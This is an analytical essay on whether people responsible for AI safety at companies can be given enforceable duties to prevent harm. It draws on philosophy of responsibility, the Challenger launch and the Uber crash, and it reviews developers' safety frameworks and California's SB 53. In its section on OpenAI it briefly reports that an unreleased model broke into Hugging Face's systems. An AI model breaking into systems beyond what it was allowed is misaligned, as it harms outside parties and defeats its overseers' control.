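# Enforceable duties to prevent harm for people responsible for AI safety in organisations

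## Duties to prevent harm and blame for harm done

A preventive duty is an obligation to guard against an injury or loss that has not yet happened. In many countries the law places such duties on individuals as well as on companies. A factory director has to look after workers' safety, a senior banker has to keep a line of business under control, and an authority can punish either of them for neglect. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also employ people whose job is to keep the systems safe. It is an open question whether a legislature or a regulator could bind those people in the same way. The duty would have to be precise enough for an authority to punish a breach even when it hurt nobody.

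Public argument about AI and responsibility often starts with an accident. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian, or a doctor follows bad advice from a diagnostic program, and people ask who is responsible. "Responsible" can describe the person whose job it was to prevent the accident, the person who caused it or the person who pays for it, and these may be three different people.

### Four senses of one word

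The usual way of distinguishing the senses of "responsible" comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in the 1960s told a story about a drunken sea captain. The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* still introduces the subject with it. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of the passengers and crew. He was drunk every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the loss of the vessel and the people on it. Rumour had it that he was insane, but his doctors considered him responsible for what he did. Later, a criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, and a civil court held him responsible for the lives and property lost.

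Role responsibility is the set of duties that came with being captain. He had them before the ship left port, whether or not he drank. Causal responsibility means only that his drinking helped cause the loss. A storm can be responsible in this sense, and Hart's captain blamed the winter storms. Liability responsibility means that the law may punish him or make him pay. Capacity responsibility is the soundness of mind without which the other judgments about him would make little sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes it as having certain powers and capacities.

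Later writers have revised the list. Vincent (2010), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, counts six concepts. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, assume capacity and replace it on the list with moral responsibility. An AI system can cause an accident and have tasks, but on their account it cannot have legal or moral duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. The duty-holder, meaning whoever a duty binds, is therefore always a human being or an organisation.

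Of the things Hart says about the captain, only his role and his capacity apply on the day he sails. Someone in charge of AI safety before a release is in much the same position, because they have duties but no harm to answer for yet.

### Seeing to it that something happens

Philosophers distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to see to it that something does or does not happen. Backward-looking responsibility is being answerable for something that has already happened, through blame, punishment or compensation. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) illustrates the first with a student who has to hand in an essay by a deadline, and the second with a judge who wants to find out who committed a killing. According to *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023), the two differ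 in the standpoint of the person making the judgment. Asking today who would be to blame if a dam burst next year is still backward-looking, because the person asking treats the burst as something that has already happened and can't be changed.

Robert Goodin (1995), in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, writes obligations in the general form "A ought to see to it that X", where A is an agent and X a state of affairs. If X is an action of A's own, he calls the obligation a duty. If X is a result, with the means left open, he calls it a responsibility. His example of a responsibility is seeing to it that a dog is fed, which is met whether the owner feeds the dog, somebody else does, or the dog finds food in a neighbour's garbage can. Lawyers call both kinds of obligation duties, so separate names are useful. A specified-act duty is a duty to perform a listed action, such as running a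 named test. An outcome duty is a duty to bring about or avoid a result, whatever the means.

According to Goodin, A must at least make sure that some process is in place that will produce X, check now and then that it still works as expected, and repair or replace it when it no longer seems likely to succeed. Someone who does none of this is irresponsible even if X comes about by luck, as when a dog gets fed although its owner never checked its bowl. This is the root of the idea of breach without harm, a failure that an authority can punish although nobody was hurt.

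Goodin draws another contrast, between acts and results, that complicates penalties. A person has either done a specified act or not, but results come in degrees, and some are ideals that nobody ever fully attains, which he calls receding targets. "No user ever gets dangerous help from this model" looks like a receding target, because a safety team can get closer to it for years without ever reaching it. Goodin sees nothing wrong with telling people to strive for an ideal and then asking how far they got. To punish someone, a court would also have to say at what point the effort fell so far short that the person deserved it.

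Van de Poel and Sand propose two conditions that a person must meet before anyone can fairly give her an obligation of this kind. She must know at least one workable process that leads to the result, and she must be able to monitor that process and step in, so that under normal circumstances the result follows. She does not have to be able to guarantee the result in all circumstances. For example, a director of a transport company must ensure that passengers travel safely, which means hiring qualified drivers, instructing them, buying safe vehicles and having mechanics inspect them. If a storm or a terrorist attack then kills passengers, she may still have done everything that her responsibility required.

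The condition about knowing a workable process is easy to meet for buses but much harder to meet for some of the risks of AI, which van de Poel and Sand list among the technologies whose risks may be uncertain or even unknown beforehand. If nobody knows how to make sure that a model will never deceive its users, then on their account it would be inappropriate to make one employee responsible for that result. However, they allow that a person may *take* responsibility for something outside her control if she can reasonably expect to gain that control, as a resident worried about traffic may run for the city council. They also allow that others can assign her such a task, though it becomes a moral responsibility only once she accepts it. Someone who takes a job as head of AI safety has arguably accepted such a task. But accepting a hard task does not mean agreeing to be fined for failing at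 it, and the safer conclusion is that the duty should cover what she can already control: which tests the team runs, who sees the results, and whether she objects to a release.

Several people may be able to prevent the same harm, so ability alone does not determine who has a duty to prevent it, and somebody has to assign that duty. *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (Hedlund, 2022) sets out grounds for assigning it, including having contributed to the problem, profiting from the activity, and holding a position with the power and knowledge to act. A person can meet any of these grounds without having done anything wrong.

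According to Hedlund, people are normally to blame for what they have caused if they understood the moral nature of the act and did not act under coercion or in ignorance. Forward-looking responsibility instead requires ability and assignment, so either kind of responsibility can exist without the other. For example, a city can have a duty to clean up a spill that it did not cause, and a passer-by can be to blame for a fire that it was nobody's job to prevent.

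Duties to prevent harm and blame for harm done are connected, however. If a person neglects her job of preventing something and it happens, others have a ground for blaming her. Similarly, Porter and colleagues say that a legal duty is necessary for liability but not sufficient. According to Goodin, duties also depend on blame, because a responsibility does not motivate people unless credit and blame come with it.

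### The words lawyers and AI companies use

A *duty*, in law, is an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce. The *standard* is how much the duty-holder has to do. It may be loose ("take reasonable care") or tight ("inspect every vehicle each month"), and how tight it should be is the subject of a long-running dispute about rules and standards. The strictest kind of duty, an absolute duty, binds the duty-holder whatever the effort, time or cost. A *breach* is a failure to meet the standard. A *sanction* is what the court or regulator then imposes, such as a fine, a ban from the profession or a prison sentence. Compensation differs from a sanction because its purpose is to make good a loss.

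*Negligence* is failing to take the care that a reasonable person doing the same job would have taken, including failing to foresee what that person would have foreseen. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me* quotes Hart's example of an exchange over a broken vase, in which one person pleads "I just didn't think" and the other replies that he should have thought. Most people side with the reply, so not having noticed a danger is often a poor excuse. Negligence is also a legal ground for suing, with four parts: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant broke that duty, the breach caused harm, and the harm was of the kind that the duty covered.

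*Strict liability* does not require fault. A manufacturer may have to pay for injuries from a defective product however careful it was, and in criminal law, as Porter and colleagues note, regulators often rely on strict offences that require no guilty state of mind. Strict liability is easy to confuse with liability for breach without harm, which removes the need to prove damage rather than fault. A speeding fine commonly requires proof of neither.

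A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify these companies by how much computing power they use in training. A *safety framework* is a developer's written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. A *model evaluation* tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it gives a beginner real help in making a biological weapon. A safety framework may list the evaluations that the developer must run before releasing a model and the results that should stop the release.

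### Breach and harm can come apart

Suppose the law requires a frontier developer's head of safety to make sure that the listed evaluations take place before each release. In the ordinary case, her team runs them, she follows up an odd result, and the developer releases the model. She has not breached her duty, and no harm occurs.

A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved both a breach of duty and harm. A self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The car carried a safety driver, whose role was to take over when the software failed. Porter and colleagues have no doubt that she was negligent, but they object that she alone carried criminal liability, although investigators had documented serious engineering failures at the company. When many people contribute to an accident, blame tends to fall on the person closest to it.

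Harm can also occur when no one has breached a duty. Suppose the head of safety's team carries out every evaluation competently, but after the release a user gets the model to help him commit a crime, using a trick that no competent tester would have anticipated. She is in the same position as the transport director after the storm. The company may still have to compensate the victims under a strict rule, and some philosophers would go further. Adams (2014) argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that fault is only one of the ways a person becomes responsible for a bad outcome. Even so, it would be odd to punish her for a breach when she did what her duty required.

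The remaining case is a breach that causes no harm. The head of safety is behind schedule, so she approves the release although nobody has run the biological-weapons evaluation. It turns out that the model has very little ability in biology. Can the law punish her?

The law can punish conduct that harms no one. Drunk driving, for example, is a crime in most places whether or not the driver hits anyone. Porter and colleagues write that an actionable harm must actually have occurred before there is any liability. That is right about negligence suits, where the claimant seeks money for a loss, but too broad for punishment. They say that they left strict criminal liability out of their scheme to keep it simple, and they define the action element of a crime as the conduct necessary for it, which need not include an injury. In their Tempe example, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment,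 which in Arizona means recklessly exposing another person to a serious risk. A death led to the prosecution, but the offence does not require one. They also cite a duty in the European Union's AI Act, under which providers of high-risk systems must assess them for conformity with the rules before putting them on the market. Once those rules apply, a provider that skips the assessment breaches that duty on the day of the launch, however well the system behaves afterwards.

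So the law can punish breach without harm, but whether it should is a harder question. One argument in favour concerns luck. Van de Poel and Sand hold that people are blameworthy only for things within their control. Two heads of safety who skip the same test have made the same decision, even if one model proves dangerous and the other harmless, because neither of them controlled that difference. Another argument is that a penalty imposed only after harm may come when nobody is left to pay it. Goodin imagines a firm that profits from a process it knows will injure people years later, then declares bankruptcy just as the costs begin to fall due.

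The argument against punishing people for breaching a preventive duty when no harm occurred is mostly about fairness to the accused, and it deserves more weight than supporters of preventive law tend to give it. When a captain loses his ship, anyone can see that something went wrong, even if it takes a trial to find out whether he was at fault. A head of safety whose model did no damage can be judged only against the wording of her duty. If the duty is only to "prevent serious harm", then read literally she kept it, because there was no serious harm. If it is to "act responsibly", she may learn what that meant only when somebody accuses her. To punish her fairly, a court or regulator has to identify something she was bound to do and did not do, such as a process she never set up, a check she skipped or a warning she left unanswered. She must also have been able to know beforehand that it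 was her responsibility.

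## How a role creates duties in business and professional ethics

A head of safety has duties that her colleagues lack. A researcher in the same organisation may know just as much about a model's dangers, but nobody could accuse him of failing to run the tests before a release, because that isn't his job. Philosophers call these duties role obligations, and they disagree about why taking a job should create them.

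### What a person accepts with a post

The philosopher Michael Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role, with content that depends on the role's purpose and force that comes from the role itself. He argues against what he calls the standard view, which holds that people acquire the duties of a job by signing on for it, and that duties nobody signed on for are doubtful at best. Simmons (2000) replies in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* that the standard view is true when suitably restated.

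For most paid jobs both views give the same answer, since hardly anyone becomes head of AI safety without agreeing to it. They give different answers when the job description leaves something out. Suppose her contract covers only testing before release, and a month after a release she sees signs that users are getting dangerous help from the model. She has to act if her duties follow from the purpose of the role, but if they follow from what she signed, she may have no more of a duty than any other researcher in the organisation.

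In *Morality and Role Obligations*, Moreau observes that any role seems to have core duties that nobody can deny while keeping the role. A commanding officer who ignores his soldiers' safety has stopped functioning as their commander. By the same reasoning, a head of safety who dismissed the reports would hold her job only in name. That seems right as ethics, but it is a weak basis for a fine because people rarely write these core duties down. Moreau also warns that institutions claim more from people than those people owe, and that a genuine moral obligation must respect the person it binds.

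The duties that come with a role are partly limited by what the person holding it agreed to. Someone whose manager adds "safety lead" to her title during a reorganisation has agreed to few new duties.

The duties of a role also depend on its authority. A person who cannot stop a release cannot have a duty to stop it, though she may have a duty to object. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, distinguish diagnosing a risk from responding to it, and suggest that someone with no solution to a problem may still be responsible for alerting others to it. This idea is useful for AI safety staff, many of whom can find a problem but cannot decide what the company does about it.

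The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American membership body, requires engineers to offer services only in areas where they are competent. A person who takes on safety work that she does not understand may therefore be at fault from the day she starts.

Resources, meaning staff, time and computing power, also matter. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Restoring Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson would judge officials by what an average official could accomplish in the circumstances. That standard protects a head of safety who had two testers and four days. But if every company gives its safety team too few resources, the average head of safety can accomplish very little, and none of them is ever at fault. A duty to ask in writing for what the work needs would solve part of this problem.

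### The Challenger launch

Engineers have long had such duties. The first rule of practice in the NSPE code is to hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public. If somebody overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The code also requires her to act as a faithful agent of her employer and keep its information confidential unless the law or the code permits disclosure. The word "paramount" means that public safety takes priority when these duties conflict, but it doesn't specify how much danger there must be for a conflict to arise.

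The best-known test of the rule is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA on a conference call that they opposed a launch the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints and let hot gas through. They advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to confer. One of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then withdrew its advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

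The engineers met the first half of the rule, because they told their employer clearly and gave reasons. The second half is harder to apply. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the officials who gave the final approval didn't know about the written advice against launching in the cold or the engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. These officials were an "appropriate authority", but the objection never reached them. Yet an engineer who has just lost an argument with four of his superiors cannot easily work out from that phrase whom to call late at night, and it would be unfair to punish him for guessing wrong.

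The vice president of engineering is a more troubling case, and his role is closer to that of a head of AI safety. He was a senior manager whose job was to give an engineering judgment, and he changed that judgment under pressure without any new data. TU Delft's *NSPE Verdict* reproduces a different case, in which the NSPE's ethics reviewers wrote that an engineer who lets her duties be compromised to the point of endangering the public does grave damage to all engineers.

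The head of engineering could have been given a more precise duty. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported a complaint, made during the inquiry, that a lot of people had voted "maybe" or had not voted, when the process should have required them to take stands and kept a record. A rule could have required him to sign a yes or a no, and to forward any written objection from his staff to whoever takes the final decision. An inspector could have checked the next day whether he had done both.

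That remedy assumes that the problem was communication. According to NASA's *Power to Explore*, this reading has dominated later writing about the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation, which she calls the normalization of deviance: over the years, people at NASA came to treat damage to the seals as normal, as NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) recounts. The Presidential Commission found that managers at NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. If that history matters most, a signature on the last evening would have come too late, and somebody needed a duty to reopen the question of the joint's safety each time a booster came back with damaged seals.

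### Loyalty to the employer

Thiokol's managers had a commercial interest in keeping their customer. Business ethicists have debated for decades how much weight a manager may give to the owners' interests when other people's interests are also at stake, and the same debate applies to an employee who wants to hold back a profitable AI model.

Milton Friedman gave the classic statement of the shareholder view in 1970, arguing that executives work for the owners and should make as much money for them as they can within the law and ethical custom. He defended this view with an argument about authority. A manager who spends the owners' money on her own idea of the public good is in effect taxing them without having been elected to do so. The same objection applies to an employee who blocks a release because she personally finds the risk too high. On this view, legislators should decide how much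 risk the public bears, because that is a political question.

R. Edward Freeman's stakeholder theory, set out in 1984, holds that managers must consider every group that can affect the company or that the company affects. The theory is strongest when the harm falls on strangers. Shareholders choose their investment, can spread their money across many firms and can lose no more than they put in, whereas a person injured by a criminal using an AI model did not agree to any risk. The usual objection is that a manager who answers to everybody can justify almost any decision by pointing to whichever group it pleased. This is a serious weakness in a theory that must support a sanction, because a court would have no ranking of interests to hold the manager to.

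Joseph Heath's market-failures view starts from the reason for allowing companies to pursue profit. Competition for profit tends to serve everyone, but only when customers know what they are buying, no firm dominates the market, and firms bear the costs they create. When a firm makes money because one of those conditions fails, for example by dumping waste on its neighbours, its profit is no longer justified, even if a loophole makes it legal. Managers should therefore not exploit such failures, but may otherwise compete hard.

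Heath's view seems the best fit for AI safety. A severe accident would mostly harm people outside the company, and the developer knows more about its model than customers or regulators do, so two of the conditions fail. On this view, a head of safety who holds back a dangerous model isn't betraying the owners, because they had no legitimate claim to profit from a risk they pushed onto others. One gap in the view is that it sets no threshold for how large a risk to strangers must be before it counts. Another is that a company that holds back alone may lose the market to a less careful rival.

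The theories disagree about whether an employee may act on her conscience. Friedman's complaint is much weaker once a legislature has imposed a duty, because elected representatives have decided the question and he accepted that business must obey the law. The shareholder view in this respect supports writing the duty into law.

### Too many hands

The Challenger launch needed the cooperation of dozens of people, none of whom decided it alone. Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), named this kind of situation the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Punishing only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent, but anyone who punishes individuals risks picking people who could not have prevented the outcome.

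Thompson (2017) still thinks that individuals escape responsibility too easily, and in *Designing Responsibility* he examines their excuses. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." A head of safety might say that the company would have replaced her with somebody more pliable. If that excuses her, it also excuses her replacement and everyone after them, so nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act. Officials also claim that they had no choice, when they usually mean that they disliked their options.

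He also recommends describing the failure narrowly. Investigators may well find out who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well, even though nobody can say which individual caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill". Similarly, for AI, "Who approved the release without the biology tests?" has an answer, even if "Who made the model unsafe?" does not.

Even so, Thompson concedes, the blame that individuals deserve often adds up to much less than the harm. He therefore proposes that an organisation appoint named overseers in advance to monitor how it works and to make or recommend changes. If they neglect that task, everyone will know whom to blame, even if many people caused the disaster itself. The overseers must be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and knowledgeable, so that they cannot plead ignorance. These requirements conflict, because the people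 who know an organisation best usually have friends there and are paid by it. A company's own head of AI safety is likely to have the knowledge but not much independence. Thompson adds that organisations need to create new offices for this task rather than write it into existing job descriptions.

After a second shuttle, Columbia, was lost in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote in *History As Cause* (2003) that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems simply through retirements, resignations and transfers.

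### Four gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can be responsible only for what they can predict and control, and that they can do neither with machines that learn. He called the result a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that this is only one of four such gaps.

A culpability gap opens when harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, as can happen when an automated car crashes. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own decisions to each other, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software reached its diagnosis. A public accountability gap opens when a government agency cannot explain a decision to citizens because a contractor's program made it.

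An active responsibility gap arises when people who build or use AI do not see that they have a duty to prevent future harm, or see it but lack the ability or the will to act. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the first failing with a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products' effects on privacy or political freedom are not her concern. They illustrate the second with soldiers who know the law of war but misuse a new weapon because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

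Assigning someone an explicit duty closes the first half of this gap almost by definition, since the manager can no longer believe that the matter isn't hers. It helps the soldiers less, because they already knew their duty. They needed training and the standing to refuse, and a head of safety needs much the same. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against what they call legal solutionism, the hope that new legal rules will suffice without changes in moral and social practice. They propose designing systems, including the people and institutions around the machines, to respond to human reasons and capacities.

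Some philosophers doubt that AI raises a new problem of responsibility. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to the problems of many hands and collective agency. Others compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comparison begs the question, because people know what reasonable care in building a bridge looks like, but the dispute is about whether anyone can set such a standard for AI. Their objection matters for sanctions because naming a duty-holder identifies whom to accuse but does not establish what she should have done.

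### The liability sink

A named duty-holder can also be the wrong person. Safety researchers use "liability sink" for someone who absorbs the blame for an AI system's behaviour without having had much control over it. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) developed a way to spot such people before an accident. They draw a diagram of everyone involved in a system, their tasks, and the data, software or warnings that pass between them. They then use a list of prompts to check whether a task is missing or assigned to someone unsuited to it, whether two people have the same task, and whether anyone is overloaded.

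They first applied it to the Uber crash in Tempe. The car's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost track of her path each time, so the warning came late. Uber had also deactivated an automatic braking system and did little to check whether its safety drivers were paying attention. The driver was distracted, but several other people's omissions had made her task harder, and those people appear in the public record only as "Uber". Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled with the victim's family out of court. The driver, the only individual visible in the documents, pleaded guilty.

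In the second example, Ryan and colleagues asked what could go wrong with a program they are developing to predict complications in patients with diabetes, and who would catch the problems. They repeatedly relied on the doctor to catch them. She should follow her patients' progress over time if the program performed inconsistently, talk to the patient if its explanation was unclear, and trust her own expertise if its prediction was wrong. Each safeguard was sensible, but the program was meant to help the doctor, and together the safeguards lengthened her consultations and increased her burden of risk.

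The evidence for the method is still thin. Ryan and colleagues already knew the outcome of the Tempe case when they drew the diagram, and for the diabetes program they rely mainly on expert and peer review. The pattern is still plausible, and a head of AI safety could easily fall into it, because each team that is unsure about a risk can write "safety to review" in its plan. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) reports that some philosophers have even proposed that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. Such a volunteer would formally close the gap in responsibility, but she would be a scapegoat if she had no control over the weapon.

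### Are AI safety staff a profession?

So far, AI safety staff who face pressure mostly cannot point to a profession with its own standards, as a doctor or a structural engineer can.

The clearest difference is in how people enter the field. To become a licensed engineer in an American state, a person normally needs an accredited degree, several years of supervised work and passes in two exams. AI safety staff come from machine learning, computer security, biology, policy and philosophy, and do not have to pass an entry exam. The council that sets the American engineering exams introduced one in software engineering in 2013, but announced in 2018 that it would end the exam, after 81 candidates had taken it over five sittings.

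Computing and engineering both have codes of conduct. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, asks its members to evaluate systems thoroughly and analyse their risks. But membership is voluntary, and the society's most severe sanction is expulsion. A state licensing board can take away an engineer's right to practise without waiting for an injury. Boards discipline engineers for putting their seal on drawings that they neither prepared nor supervised, even if the building is sound. Punishing a breach that caused no harm works here because the forbidden act is so specific.

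The seal also gives an engineer the power to hold up a project. The law requires a seal on the plans for many kinds of structure, so if she withholds hers, the project cannot proceed until the client finds another engineer willing to risk his own licence. A head of AI safety has a veto only if her company grants her one, and if it punishes her for speaking up, she may have to rely on whistleblower laws.

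This comparison makes engineering look somewhat better than it is. Most American engineers hold no licence, because many states exempt those who work for manufacturers, and an engineer in a rocket factory may have no more protection than a machine-learning researcher. People can also have legal duties without belonging to a profession. Company directors, for example, have legal duties but need no exam. The lack of agreed practice is a bigger obstacle to enforceable duties in AI safety. Ryan and colleagues find limited consensus on good practice in developing safe machine learning, despite a large number of standards. A licensing board for AI safety could punish someone for signing a test report she never read, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether she had chosen the right tests.

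### When luck holds

In his 1979 essay on moral luck, Thomas Nagel imagined a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. People blame him for a death if a child runs into the road and he cannot stop, but only for poor maintenance if no child appears, although he did nothing differently. Nagel thought people hold two conflicting beliefs, that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control and that a driver who kills a child deserves more blame than an equally negligent driver who does not.

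In 1985, shuttle managers formally restricted launches because of repeated damage to the seals in a booster joint, then waived the restriction for flight after flight. If those waivers were careless, they were careless even for the flights that returned safely, just as a careless driver is careless even when lucky enough to avoid an accident.

One argument for punishing a careless head of safety less if, by luck, no harm results is that punishment is imposed partly on behalf of victims, and in that case there are none. Custers and colleagues suggest in reply that creating danger can count as doing harm in itself. That stretches the word "harm", but it fits how people feel when they learn that an airline flew them in an unsafe plane.

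The philosopher David Lewis offered a cleverer defence of unequal punishment. If the law punishes severely only when harm results, every careless person enters a kind of lottery. The more danger she creates, the worse her odds, so the arrangement may be fair even though equally careless people are punished differently. But the argument works badly for rare disasters. Nearly every careless officer would escape severe punishment, and if one did cause a disaster, there might be nobody left to punish her.

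A good outcome is also sometimes evidence that someone was less careless than they seemed. An officer who skipped a test because she had sound reasons to think the model harmless was less careless than one who skipped it because she was behind schedule. But that difference depends on what each officer knew beforehand, which a court can examine whether or not anyone was hurt.

When two officers neglect the same task with the same knowledge, they should receive the same sanction for the neglect, based on the risk they could see, even if only one officer's neglect causes harm. The harm can still determine who owes compensation, and it may support a separate charge for causing a death. Equal treatment is hard in practice because neglect is usually investigated only after an accident. A regulator who wants to treat both officers alike therefore has to look for breaches when nothing seems wrong.

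## Who is bound now: AI safety roles in companies and in law

Many people at AI companies have safety in their job titles, but a regulator could punish hardly any of them for neglecting their duties. The biggest developers have assigned staff to manage severe risks under policies that the companies wrote and can change. The main American and European laws on frontier AI impose duties and fines on companies. Some Chinese laws also apply to individual managers, and a bill in the US Congress would allow prison sentences, but only for people who defy a government order.

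### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

The post closest to the head of safety in the earlier examples is at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its safety framework, committed the company to having a Responsible Scaling Officer. He oversaw how staff carried out the policy, received reports of violations, and had to tell the board promptly about any that created a material risk of catastrophe. He also had the authority to decide, jointly with the chief executive, whether the tests and safeguards were good enough for a release.

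In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan could hardly claim not to understand the models, but he had less independence because he was overseeing research that he helped to lead. Thompson's advice to create a new office for an overseer, instead of adding the task to an existing job, fits this case well.

The policy changes often. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them from 2026. Version 3.0, in February 2026, introduced published lists of safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all the models the company has deployed. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company also dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.1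 then made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This affects what a safety officer can be held responsible for, because failing to call a pause breaches the policy only if the policy requires one.

Some decisions now need approval from above the officer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists. The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors. Since April 2026 it can also request an outside review of the Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. These changes let more people see the risks, but they neither give the Trust a say in who holds the officer's post nor protect him from losing it.

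In October 2024, Anthropic reported several lapses in its first year under the policy but did not publicly name or penalise anyone. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. The company judged that none of the lapses posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months to avoid rushed tests.

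That may well have been the right response to a three-day delay, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses. The breach caused no harm, but Anthropic itself got to move the deadline it had missed. An outside regulator could have accepted the same explanation without moving the deadline.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, separates the people who advise from the person who decides. Before a release, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities and compile the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers whether the model has crossed one of the framework's danger thresholds. If it has, the group also judges whether the planned safeguards reduce the risk enough. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive, or someone they designate, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining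 risk.

The same executive appoints the group's members for one-year terms, picks its chair, and can decide without the group's participation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. So the advisers cannot stop a release, and the most anyone could require of them is to advise honestly and in time.

OpenAI has dealt with part of what went wrong before the Challenger launch. It has committed to documenting the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. People outside the final meeting could therefore find a record of an objection.

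In December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of its preparedness framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The job sounds like that of the head of safety in the earlier examples, but the framework's rules on decision-making give the head of preparedness no vote on a release and do not oblige OpenAI to keep the post. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains. Even if the report was right, it is not clear that OpenAI broke any of its published rules.

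Other wording in the framework also makes breaches hard to find. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that none of its models had "Critical" abilities, the highest danger level, and that it expected to update the framework before one did. In August 2026 it announced that Astra, an upcoming model, may have reached that level in cybersecurity. By then another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework. The update was late by OpenAI's own account, but the company had only said it expected to make it in time, so the delay broke no promise.

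If an employee reports a violation and OpenAI confirms it, the company commits to taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action". It doesn't specify whether that means retraining or dismissing someone, or changing the procedure.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers rely more on committees, or on decision-makers whom outsiders cannot identify. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company submits plans for dealing with a dangerous ability to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council for approval. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, an unnamed leadership team decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release.

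xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 comes nearer to identifying individuals. It provides for "risk owners", for example one for weapons of mass destruction and one for loss of control, each with responsibility for reducing the risk in that area. A risk owner at least has a defined subject to answer for, which a member of a large committee does not. But the title doesn't come with a stated power to stop a release, or with a stated penalty for neglect.

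In all five companies, leaders largely choose the people who check on them and can move those people to other work. An employer can dismiss a head of safety for skipping the biology tests or, unless the law protects her, for insisting on them.

### How California enforces company promises

California has turned some company promises into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and a company that fails to follow its own framework is in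 violation even if nobody gets hurt.

So the law on frontier AI already punishes companies for a breach even if it causes no harm. SB 53 requires a company to have internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework. But it does not require the company to put a particular person in charge of those practices, and it sets no fine for an employee or director who ignores them.

A company also has some choice about which promises California can enforce. OpenAI offers its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and presented it in May 2026 as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

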